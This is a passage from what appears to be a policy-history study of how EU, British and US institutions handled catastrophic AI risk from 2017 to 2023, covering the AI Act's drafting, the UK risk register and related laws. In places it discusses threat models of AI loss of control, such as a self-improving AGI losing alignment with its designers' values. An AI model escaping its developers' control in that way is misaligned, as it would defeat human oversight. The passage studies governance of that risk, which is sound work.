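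Article 114 did not rule out questions about catastrophe, and the EU later used it for the final Act's rules on models with systemic risk. But it required officials to begin with a barrier to trade, and in 2021 there was no barrier related to catastrophic risk. A reporting duty would therefore have been harder to defend, though a draft law in one large member state might have supplied the barrier.

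### A department that funded AI and wrote its rules

The Commission's departments, called directorates-general, each answer to a politician called a commissioner. The one for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, known as DG CONNECT, already funded research on robotics and AI and ran much of the EU's programme for a digital single market. In October 2017 the heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI by early 2018. DG CONNECT had the budget, staff and contacts to produce one quickly.

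In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, drafted by its legal affairs committee, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The resolution also acknowledged that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The Commission did not create the agency, and AI stayed with a department that had many other responsibilities.

The Commission's April 2018 strategy aimed to strengthen research and industry, prepare workers for change, and provide an ethical and legal framework. The Commission wanted public and private investment in AI to reach €20 billion by the end of 2020. After that, it proposed at least €7 billion from two EU programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, according to The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Even on ethics, Andrus Ansip, the vice-president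 for the digital single market, spoke for the Commission. His statement, in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say*, began with the benefits of AI, such as diagnosing cancer. From December 2019 DG CONNECT reported to Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market.

The same department paid for AI and wrote the rules for it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done for reactors. Unlike that commission, DG CONNECT did not expect to inspect anybody. Under the proposal, member states would name authorities to apply the law, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. DG CONNECT's conflict of interest was therefore in drafting the rules, because a heavy one could hurt firms and laboratories it was trying to help. But it proposed fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so I don't think the record shows that it was simply lenient. Officials who fund laboratories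 may also understand them better than a regulator who meets them only after an accident.

The lead department had to consult others before the Commission could adopt the text. DG GROW dealt with industry and product rules, DG JUST with data protection, consumers and discrimination, and DG HOME with police and borders. The proposal has provisions in each of these areas, including links to existing product laws, protection of fundamental rights and exceptions for the police. The departments negotiated in private, so we can only guess who asked for what.

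### The experts' quarrel over long-term concerns

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It asked them to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments, as Avin and Belfield describe in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*. DG CONNECT provided the mailbox the public could use to reach them.

The group, usually called the AI HLEG, published draft guidelines that December. It listed covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons among its critical concerns, along with a passage on "potential longer-term concerns". The group wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely but could do very great harm. In a footnote, it explained that an AGI able to build more powerful successors might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because its goals might not survive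 each round of self-improvement. The group wanted resources invested in reducing the uncertainty about long-term risks. It admitted that the passage had been "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for views.

The draft guidelines had received more than 500 comments by February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The respondents included two specialists in existential risk, Avin and Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University.

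In the final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, the group shortened the long-term section to a brief paragraph and a footnote. The paragraph kept the same heading and called for regular assessments because the possible effects were so large and so uncertain. The footnote named AGI and superintelligence among the examples and added that many members thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* was therefore wrong to report that only a footnote remained. The group did remove the call to invest resources and the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose alignment, so a reader could still learn that some experts were worried, but not why.

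Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members, counted 26 industry representatives among the 52 and only four ethics experts. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had been asked to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry members had pushed to delete the term. But the two members whom Klöver and Fanta name as threatening to resign over the long-term passage, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, were academics who worked on AI ethics.

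In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best document in the world on the subject. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes his complaint that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", which is harsher than the final wording deserves. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Olle Häggström (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft text for the guidelines, expressed similar disappointment. None of their joint work made it into the final version.

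This episode comes close to the standard of proof that Bachrach and Baratz set for a nondecision, because we know who raised the question and who resisted it. But the resistance came from experts who did not believe in the danger, and there is no sign that DG CONNECT ordered the cuts. The Commission may have influenced the outcome by choosing the members, half of whom came from the industry it wanted to promote. It also assigned nobody to make the regular assessments. The pilot of the guidelines that it started that June, mentioned in Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), tested whether organisations could use the group's checklist.

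### From a promise on ethics to a draft law

In July 2019, before she became president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. On 19 February 2020, within that period, she instead published a White Paper, a discussion document that sets out options for a law.

The Commission wanted to promote the use of AI and deal with the risks of "certain uses", as Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026) recount in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*. It suggested that strict rules apply only where both the sector and the use were risky. Healthcare was a risky sector, for example, but the rules would not cover a hospital's appointment system, because a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone. The Commission said at the outset that it was not dealing with military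 AI.

The public consultation drew 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent a third of them, businesses almost 30 percent and civil society groups 13 percent. In the Tagesspiegel Background article *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

Officials then compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI, the same rules with voluntary codes for everything else, and binding rules for all AI. They chose the fourth, which combined binding rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for the rest. The options differed in how much AI the law would cover and how strictly, but none based either on a model's capabilities. Britain's Office for AI had similar choices that year, although its ministers were much less keen on new legislation.

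### A law built like the rules for toys and lifts

The proposal of 21 April 2021 was meant to make Europe a global hub for trustworthy AI, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its drafters borrowed a method the EU had used for products since the 1980s. Legislators set broad safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, and attaches the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, which allows the product to be sold in every member state.

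| Treatment in the proposal | Example | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A government scoring citizens' general trustworthiness | No sale or use |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants; a safety part in a lift | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and a CE mark |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
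| Everything else | A spam filter | Nothing new; voluntary codes |

Article 114 shaped much of this text. The first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), gives the law's purpose as improving the internal market. It also provides for the free movement of AI-based goods and services, which the tobacco ban had not guaranteed. The first article, in a version that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated for governments' comments, lays down rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, none of which a developer did by training a model and keeping it in the laboratory.

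The proposal based a system's risk on its intended purpose, defined as the use its provider intended. This is sensible for a product such as a lift, whose maker knows what it will be used for. The proposal also required providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that their intended purpose had already made high-risk.

The drafters considered harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 114 requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes rules on health, safety and consumers, and the fundamental rights came from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These categories are broad enough to include death on any scale, but in practice the drafters applied them to individuals, such as lift passengers or job applicants, and set no separate test for a national or global disaster.

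The proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. EU foreign and security policy falls under a separate part of the treaties, where governments mostly decide unanimously and cannot pass ordinary legislation, so military AI remained with defence ministries. Limits on police use of live facial recognition have little to do with trade, so the drafters needed a second legal basis for them, Article 16 on data protection.

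Kop's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* highlights the "sandboxes" in which developers could try out systems under a regulator's supervision, which were meant to keep the rules from stifling innovation.

### A product that can do almost anything

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act listed eight areas in which a system could be high-risk, in addition to its rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Producing text was not one of those areas. A company that sold access to a large language model and described its purpose as producing text would therefore have had few duties beyond making sure that people knew when they were talking to a machine.

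If a customer used a developer's model to rank job applicants, the draft would have classed the resulting tool as high-risk and treated the customer as its provider. The heaviest duties would then have fallen on the customer, which would have had to document the training data and show that the tool was accurate and robust. But only the original developer knew what data it had used and could retrain the model.

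Suppose the model could help a novice attack a power grid. Critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply, was one of the eight areas, but the entry covered only AI used as a safety component in running that supply, not AI used to attack it. An attacker would be unlikely to declare an intended purpose, and the developer could truthfully say that it had not intended the model for attacks. The Commission could add high-risk uses without a new law, but only within the same eight areas.

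A worried member state might not have been able to fill the gap on its own. Under the first recital, the regulation was meant to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless it authorised them to. If a government had wanted to license powerful models, opponents could therefore have objected that the EU had already settled the matter by leaving such models unregulated.

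### What governments changed in 2022

The member states negotiate in the Council of the EU, which a different country chairs every six months. In November 2021 Slovenia, then the chair, circulated a compromise that mentioned general-purpose AI for the first time. It made explicit that selling such a system would not by itself bring the provider under the law, and that whoever gave it a regulated purpose would be responsible. The Future of Life Institute, the American charity that had followed the White House workshops in 2016, had already asked the EU to cover these systems.

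France took the opposite approach in May 2022. Its text required a provider whose general-purpose system might be used in a high-risk way to meet several of the high-risk requirements itself, including those on risk management, data and robustness. This moved some duties back to the firm that could carry them out. The provider could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

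On 6 December 2022, under Czech chairmanship, the governments agreed on a common position. They kept the principle that the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force to work out how. They also excluded national security and systems built solely for scientific research. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to have much effect on the text.

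In all these versions, a general-purpose system mattered because somebody might use it for one of the listed purposes. The Council debated who should pay for compliance, and at what point in the chain from developer to customer. It did not propose testing whether a model could assist an attack or evade its developers' control. Companies had reasons to lobby for this outcome. Vanhoonacker and colleagues cite a count of 1,111 meetings about the Act between lobbyists and EU politicians or their staff from 2020 to 2024. But lobbying is a weak explanation for the gap in the original proposal, because large language models received little attention in Brussels when DG CONNECT wrote it.

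### Did "risk" serve the market or protect people?

The Commission presented its approach as proportionate, with stricter rules for greater risks. Regine Paul, a political scientist, doubts that this explains its appeal. In *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (2024), she argues that the language of risk helped the Commission build a competitive European market for AI. Nobody knew in 2020 where the dangers of AI began and ended. By sorting uses into a few forbidden ones, a tightly controlled group and a large remainder, officials made this uncertain field one that companies could invest in. The bans and strict rules also gave European AI a selling point, since customers around the world could trust it. Paul's argument draws on a large set of official documents and on interviews with experts.

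Much of the record fits Paul's account. Ansip began with benefits, and the 2018 strategy put investment before ethics. Ebers gives her some indirect support in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He favours risk-based regulation but finds that important provisions of the final Act do not follow that approach. If officials had cared only about matching rules to danger, we would expect a closer fit, but hurried drafting and political compromise also produce a poor fit. Paul does not treat the strict rules as empty, although she adds that the control of high-risk systems was tight "at least discursively".

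Marušić takes a more favourable view of the EU's power to legislate for the single market. She thinks the EU now uses Article 114 for more than removing obstacles to trade. In the digital field, it is creating what she calls a "common regulated market", in which firms gain access to customers throughout the EU but must respect public interests such as non-discrimination and human oversight. On this view, a law about trade gives job applicants real protection against biased hiring programs, because a maker cannot lawfully sell such a program without dealing with the bias.

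She has reservations too. Legislators who treat AI as a product tend to turn rights into conformity checks and documentation, and a system outside the high-risk list may violate rights with little resistance. If protecting rights became the law's central aim, Article 114 might no longer support it. She points out that the EU itself added the article on data protection as a second legal basis. Paul and Marušić therefore disagree less than one might expect, since an applicant can benefit even if a company complies only because it wants to sell. Neither account provides a reason for anyone to examine a dangerous model that its developer does not want to sell.

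Engel (2025) argues in *Licence to Regulate* that Article 114 has become the "default option" for EU digital law, which officials prefer for pragmatic reasons even when a more specialised article exists. Her main example is the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms and could arguably have been based on the treaty's competition rules. The AI Act had no such obvious alternative, but the habit Engel describes suggests why the Commission might have chosen Article 114 without much thought. This habit resembles one of Allison's routines. Officials who have used the same article for a decade know which arguments it requires, and they collect evidence of differing national laws because they will need it later.

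### The treaty's influence and the department's

The AI Act proposal's treatment of AI as a product may reflect its legal basis, Article 114, as well as the influence of DG CONNECT, which was in charge of it. Two other departments prepared proposals under the same article, and comparing them can help us separate the two influences. On the day the Commission proposed the AI Act, it also proposed new rules on machinery. DG GROW was responsible for these, and it asked whether a machine with a learning component was safe to work beside. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it withdrew in 2025. DG JUST had prepared the directive, and it asked how a victim could prove in court that an AI system had caused the damage.

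The treaty seems to have determined the form of these laws, since each had to include an argument about trade between member states. The harms officials looked for depended more on their departments' remits. This supports the prediction that bodies sharing responsibility for AI policy will each ask their own question, even when they serve the same president and use the same legal power.

Krasner would point to von der Leyen, without whom there might have been no law in 2021. Her promise put AI on the agenda, and she could have rejected the draft. But she had asked for legislation on human and ethical implications, and her officials produced a system of CE marks, standards and market surveillance. Kingdon described a similar division between leaders and career officials. In 2018, a member of the expert group also argued that self-improving AI might escape its designers' intentions, but he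 lost the argument to other experts before it could reach the president or test the limits of the treaty.

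## National risk assessment, 2019 to 2022: a risk without an owner

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of Britain's Cabinet Office, was responsible for preparing for disasters in general, unlike a business ministry, a standards institute or an army. Every two years it compiled the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of the gravest dangers to the country, whether accidental or deliberate. The 2019 edition listed about 130. Of all British officials, the secretariat's staff should have been the most likely to consider catastrophic AI risk without waiting for a technology policy.

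The government publishes a shorter version of the list, the National Risk Register. The December 2020 edition had 38 entries, none of them on AI. The classified version may have included AI, but the public register covered cyber attacks and chemical weapons, so secrecy is not an obvious reason to leave AI out.

Officials were willing to add risks. At a House of Lords committee hearing, transcribed as *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), David Blagden of Exeter University said that the government had listed 15 categories of risk in 2010, 20 in 2015 and 38 in 2020. He thought politicians preferred long lists and broad categories because they did not want events to prove them wrong. Given that incentive, adding AI would have been an easy precaution.

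### From a department's portfolio to a score

The same committee, which the Lords had set up during the Covid-19 pandemic, set out how officials made the list in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. Each department scanned its own policy area for dangers. The environment department, for example, looked for environmental ones.
2. For each danger, the department wrote a "reasonable worst case", a scenario somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.
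3. The secretariat and groups of outside experts challenged the scenario.
4. The department scored how likely the scenario was within the next two years, from one to five. Each extra point meant ten times more likely.
5. It scored the impact from one to five, again in tenfold steps, by looking at harm to people, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and foreign relations.
6. Scientific advisers, deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers approved the results.
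7. A lead department took charge of planning for the risk, and its secretary of state answered for the plans.

Departments proposed the risks in their own areas and later became responsible for preparing for them. A danger that fell in no department's area therefore had no obvious department to propose it or prepare for it.

The choice of scenario could matter more than the scores. In the 2017 register, officials rated a new infectious disease as fairly likely, four out of five, but imagined a small outbreak that might kill up to 100 people in Britain. They wrote that an influenza pandemic might kill as many as 750,000, and they prepared mainly for influenza. By 18 November 2021, doctors had recorded Covid-19 as the cause of 166,730 deaths. A department with "AI failure" on its list could have made the same mistake by picturing a crash in automated share trading.

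Once a department was assigned a risk, nobody in government formally checked its plans. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat, described its approach as "carrot rather than stick". The secretariat could encourage departments to work together and settle their disputes, but it could not audit their plans or force them to write any. Witnesses told the House of Lords that naming a lead department was sensible in theory, but that in practice other departments tended not to work on the risk. Charlotte Pickles, who directed the think tank Reform, said that the education ministry had no specific policy for a pandemic, although a pandemic had been among the government's top risks for a decade.

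Ministers had little to do with the risk assessment before the final approval. Hargreaves was "pretty sure" that departments showed their assessments to their secretaries of state, and thought the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". The cabinet subcommittee that approved the 2019 edition stopped meeting that July. Krasner had conceded that departments may settle policy themselves when leaders are not paying attention, and in this case the officials thought it was good that leaders were not involved.

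### The volcano that nobody had listed

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began a 39-day eruption. Twelve European countries closed some 300 airports for about a week because they feared that ash would damage aircraft engines. The closures affected seven million passengers and cost the airlines $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 edition of Britain's risk register mentioned volcanoes. Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland", although those volcanoes erupt often.

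The government made the transport ministry and the Foreign Office the lead departments for the crisis. It added volcanoes to later registers, but the House of Lords found that in 2020 the entry was still mainly about Iceland, where the eruption behind the crisis had occurred.

The explanation that fitted the defence bodies best was that officials ignored AGI because they did not believe it was coming. The volcanic ash case shows that a government can also overlook a danger that every relevant expert accepts. Geologists understood eruptions and airlines knew what ash does to an engine, but the danger began as a geological event abroad and reached Britain as a transport problem, and no department was responsible for connecting the two.

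The parallel is imperfect. An official could have looked up Iceland's long record of eruptions, but there was no such record for loss of control over AI. A week of grounded flights also settled who should take the lead on volcanic ash. And by 2021, loss of control over AI had been the subject of books, conferences and official reports, so the secretariat had almost certainly heard of it.

The peers took evidence on AI from researchers at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Three of the committee's twelve members, including the astronomer Lord Rees, declared links with the first. The committee also read part of the classified assessment, but could not publish its contents.

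### Scoring loss of control

*Three lines of defence*, the philosopher Toby Ord's written evidence to the committee, put the chance of an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could never recover, at 1 in 6 within a century. Ord worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had written a book on such catastrophes. He gave estimates that an official could have tried to score. The largest was 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI, whose aims conflict with people's. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He called these "rough personal estimates" and warned that other experts would differ.

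The official has to convert a risk over a century into a risk over two years. If the risk is the same in each of the century's fifty two-year periods, it is about 10 percent divided by 50, or 0.2 percent, per period. (Compounding gives 0.21 percent.) The even spread is only an illustration. Ord did not propose one, and the danger presumably depends on when somebody builds a sufficiently capable system.

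The table shows what happens to the same 10 percent when officials disagree about timing.

| Belief about when the danger falls | Next 2 years | Next 5 years | Next 15 years | Next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the century | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Half of it in the first 20 years, the rest evenly afterwards | 0.5% | 1.25% | 3.75% | 5.6% |
| None for 25 years, then evenly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

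An official who thinks AGI is at least 25 years away can agree with Ord about the risk over the century and still put the two-year likelihood at zero. That official would give the risk the lowest score on the scale or never propose it. Belief in that timeline was common then, and official reviewers in the United States shared it.

Hargreaves defended the two-year limit by arguing that officials can describe a risk in more detail, and with more certainty, over a short period than a long one. That is true of floods and strikes. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser in 2021, told the committee that "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, added that officials also needed to consider a risk's "velocity", or how fast an unlikely event can become likely. This seems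 especially relevant to AI, where an official who waited for the two-year likelihood to rise might have very little time left to hire staff.

The committee recommended assessing risks over five years, with an additional 15-year assessment for the most serious, chronic or unlikely ones. For AI, this would have helped less than one might expect, because each point on the likelihood scale stands for a factor of ten. If the danger is spread evenly over time, extending the assessment period from two years to five adds less than half a point, and extending it from two to fifteen adds less than one. If an official expects no danger for 25 years, neither extension changes the score.

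The impact scale was also a problem because it stopped at five. If, for illustration, a score of one began at ten deaths and each step were tenfold, a score of five would begin at 100,000. Officials would then have to give the same score to a disaster that killed 100,000 people and to one that killed everybody.

Such a scale can hide a large number of expected deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of Britain's 67 million people, a 0.2 percent chance of one in any two-year period amounts to 134,000 expected deaths, about four fifths of the Covid-19 deaths that doctors had recorded by November 2021. This rough estimate depends on Ord's guess, and an official could reasonably refuse to base a budget on it. But an official who entered a low likelihood and a five for impact would also have been guessing, and the form would have made the guess look more precise.

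The House of Lords made a similar criticism of the whole method. It found that estimates of likelihood could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doubted that they were a sound basis for setting priorities. It proposed a second chart plotting each risk's impact against the country's vulnerability to it. It also wanted officials to group risks by how governments need to manage them, using a scheme by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. One of Renn's groups, "Pandora's box", covers dangers of uncertain likelihood and impact that would cause widespread, irreversible damage.

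Loss of control over AI would have fit fairly well in a national risk assessment that asked how well the government would cope. Officials could have acted without first agreeing on a probability. In 2021, they would have found that the government had few people who could examine an advanced model.

### Three posts in the business ministry

Ord also told the committee who should own such risks. He borrowed an industry structure called "three lines of defence", in which the people who run an operation manage its risks, a separate office supervises them, and an independent body audits both.

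| Part of the proposal | Where it would sit | Staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight risk units | Inside departments and other public bodies | Two to six each | £2.08 million |
| Deputy national security adviser and an Office for Risk Management | Centre of government | 11 | £1 million |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | Outside government | 13 | £1.02 million |
| Fund for first projects | Under the deputy adviser | Varies by project | £4.14 million |

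With rounding, this came to £8.26 million a year. The eight units would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work. Ord reported that philanthropists might pay part of the cost and that about twenty experts had expressed interest in leading or joining the new bodies.

Ord proposed putting the AI unit in the business ministry, one of the Office for AI's two parent ministries. It would cost about £260,000 a year and have three staff: one to run it, one to deal with the Office for Risk Management, and one to deal with the rest of the ministry. The biological unit would have six staff, although Ord thought AI was three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe.

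The fund, more than half of which was for AI, would have paid for most of the technical work. Ord wanted six experts to track progress in the field and another sixteen specialists in departments across government. He also proposed free computing power for safety researchers, but did not estimate its cost.

Ord was very worried about AI, yet he gave it to the ministry responsible for growth. He insisted that the units be "completely embedded" in their departments, presumably because officials tend to ignore outsiders. The Atomic Energy Commission had shown the danger of putting safety staff inside a body that promotes the technology, so Ord wanted the unit supervised from the centre and audited from outside. This might have worked, but a team of three would have needed strong backing to oppose the ministry's other plans.

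Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that any arrangement inside government would work. He told a House of Lords committee that a minister for resilience would be "starved of funds", because no minister of that rank could make the Treasury pay for something that was not happening instead of something that was. He wanted an independent body with legal powers to report every year on whether the government had acted. The committee largely agreed, and recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a chief risk officer, to audit departments.

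The Treasury's discounting rules, which several witnesses blamed, cannot be the main reason officials neglected AI. Under these rules, officials count a future benefit for less than a present one. At the standard rate of 3.5 percent a year, £1 billion of benefit in 30 years is worth about £356 million today, a loss of roughly two thirds, whereas an official who puts the probability of the risk at zero removes the whole benefit at any discount rate.

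The government adopted neither Ord's plan nor the committee's new office. It kept the system of lead departments in its resilience framework of December 2022. It did lengthen the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and it listed AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 register.

### What the 2021 strategy promised

The British government wrote about AGI in one public document of these years, the National AI Strategy, which came from the side of government concerned with economic growth. Published in September 2021, the strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and the business and digital secretaries signed its foreword. It called for investment in people, data and computing, the spread of AI to every region and industry, and rules that would encourage innovation while protecting the public.

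Officials were cautious about AGI. They recalled that researchers since the 1950s had repeatedly promised results that stayed "about 20 years away", and said that the government's "first focus" was on systems that already existed. But they wrote that worry about AI with the wrong aims extended beyond the fringes of the field. They took "the firm stance" that the government should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer it in a peaceful direction.

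The last part of the strategy ended with ten actions, two of which dealt with these dangers. Under action 9, the Office for AI was to coordinate the assessment of long-term risks. Under action 10, the government would work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

Action 10 was worded differently in the timetable at the front of the strategy, where the aim was to understand what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". A growth unit could accept this version more easily because it paired progress with safety. Of the 39 actions in the timetable, only two were directly about long-term or catastrophic danger. The other was to set up "horizon scanning", a systematic search for early signs of change, so that the government would know more about AI safety.

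The strategy attached no budget, staff numbers or named official to any of these promises. It was more specific about growth, listing up to £100 million for doctoral training centres that would produce 1,000 PhDs and up to 2,500 places on conversion courses. Other actions began with "publish", "launch" or "pilot", so an outsider could tell whether the government had done them. It is much harder to tell whether officials have coordinated a process or understood a risk, particularly when no other department has work on the subject to coordinate.

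By the end of 2022, the record looked like this:

| Promise | Deadline in the strategy | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for AI assurance | December 2021 | Published in December 2021 |
| Defence AI Strategy | December 2021 | Published in June 2022 |
| Pilot of a hub for technical standards | March 2022 | Hub opened in October 2022 |
| White Paper on regulating AI | Early 2022 | Unfinished; appeared in March 2023 |
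| Horizon scanning for AI safety | March 2022 | No published findings |
| Assessment of long-term risks (action 9) | None | No published assessment |
| Work on catastrophic risks (action 10) | September 2022 or later | No published findings |

In February 2022 the government also announced £23 million for scholarships in AI and data science. It opened a visa route for graduates of leading foreign universities in May and published an action plan on the strategy's progress in July.

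Officials may have done more in private. Some of the work on catastrophic risks would have involved intelligence that they could not publish, and the deadline for the work had barely arrived. Britain also had three prime ministers in 2022, which delayed much ordinary business. The White Paper came out a year late even though it was central to the Office for AI's remit, so AGI was not the only subject the office neglected. But the office did eventually finish the White Paper, for ministers who were asking for it.

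Suzanne Raine, a lecturer at Cambridge University, had described this kind of problem to the House of Lords eight months before the strategy came out. She said terrorism was different from most risks because a dedicated body received all the available information, watched for changes and could issue a formal warning that obliged somebody to act. For many other risks, she said, officials across government wrote papers and sent them to one another, "but who decides when to do anything about any of it?"

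AI safety was in this position by 2022. The Office for AI had to coordinate assessments, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat kept the list of national risks. In June 2021 the prime minister announced a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy, which was to search for emerging technologies, but the committee found that there were no plans to use the office's findings in the risk assessment. The government never publicly named a lead department for loss of control over AI.

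This is good evidence for the prediction that a question outside every remit gets little work even when individuals take it seriously. It also complicates the prediction, because ministers had put the question inside a remit by September 2021, but the Office for AI lacked money, specialists, a deadline and a superior who wanted to see the answer. Official language about AGI is a poor guide to whether an office has any of these. In December 2025 a minister told the Lords that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The wording had hardly changed in four years, but by then the government had an institute with staff to study the risks.

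### What Congress asked for in December 2022

The United States assigned responsibility for catastrophic risk in general more clearly. On 23 December 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which organises the federal response to disasters, to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. They had to consult other government bodies, including the White House science office and the departments responsible for energy, health and foreign affairs. The first report was due within a year, and later ones every ten years.

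In the Act, Congress gave examples of threats, including severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in the climate, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. It did not name AI, which plainly falls under the last category, but an agency with no interest in AI could have assessed only engineered viruses there.

The Act avoided two of the British problems by requiring estimates for the next 30 years and a list of possible threats that included very unlikely ones. The longer period matters for AI. In the earlier example, the official who expected no danger for 25 years put the risk at zero over two, five and fifteen years. Over thirty years, the official would have had to put it at about 0.7 percent, which is small but would have been a reason to include AI on the list.

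Rob Portman and Gary Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, had introduced the bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. As with the National AI Initiative Act, the lawmakers gave the work to a department that their own committee oversaw. Nobody in that department had published a request for the task, so the question came from elected politicians rather than officials, as Krasner would expect.

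The choice of department still affected what Congress asked for. Besides the assessment, the Act required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, such as food, water, shelter and medical care, after a catastrophe. FEMA knows how to do this, and such a strategy would be valuable after an eruption or during a pandemic. It would be much less useful against loss of control of an AI system, where the best chance to act comes before the developer finishes or releases it. The Act gave neither FEMA nor its parent department any new power to inspect a model or obtain information from its developer.

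Researchers at RAND produced the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. They listed AI as one of six hazards, alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They warned that AI could make several of the others worse, destabilise governments and economies, and possibly leave people without control over their own future. They had been asked a broad question about catastrophe and included AI without being told to look for it. But they were writing almost two years after ChatGPT's release, when far more people took the danger seriously, and we cannot know whether they would have included AI in 2019.

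## Changes of owner and changes of question, 2023 to 2026

By October 2024, when RAND's researchers listed AI among six catastrophic hazards, Britain, the United States and the EU had all hired people to study the most capable models. The new staff worked inside ministries and agencies that already owned AI policy rather than in new independent agencies, though the British ministry was itself less than two years old. These arrangements, and the changes that followed up to the end of 2026, allow a rough test of the prediction that a new owner brings new questions. If ownership was the cause, officials should have started asking about loss of control only after AI policy moved to a new owner.

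A government could also try to change the question more easily, by adding a unit to the ministry that already owned AI policy or by giving that ministry new instructions. Where this worked, the ministry can't have been much of an obstacle to the change.

### A new British ministry with the old priorities

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. He built it from parts of the business and digital ministries, which had shared the Office for AI, so a single ministry now owned AI policy. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) lists six priorities for DSIT, including more private research spending, better broadband and the Online Safety Bill. The list mentions AI once, at the end of the fifth priority, where "our pro-innovation approach to regulating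 AI" follows two bills on data and digital markets.

Michelle Donelan, the ministry's first secretary of state, called it "key to the Government's plan to grow the economy" in the UK government's *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at cabinet table*. Later that year, in *Science and Technology Update*, she told the Commons that the ministry's single mission was to make Britain "a science and technology superpower". The National Audit Office (2023) still listed the same six priorities that December.

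On the same day, Sunak also moved national security checks on investment from the business ministry to the Cabinet Office. He was therefore willing to take a security task away from officials whose main job was growth, but he evidently did not yet think of AI as a security task.

### The taskforce changed its question before it changed ministry

In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in April it gave the taskforce £100 million. From the start, the taskforce was meant to work on safety, but also to build "sovereign" British capability and get public services and companies to use the technology. A growth ministry could have proposed most of these aims by itself.

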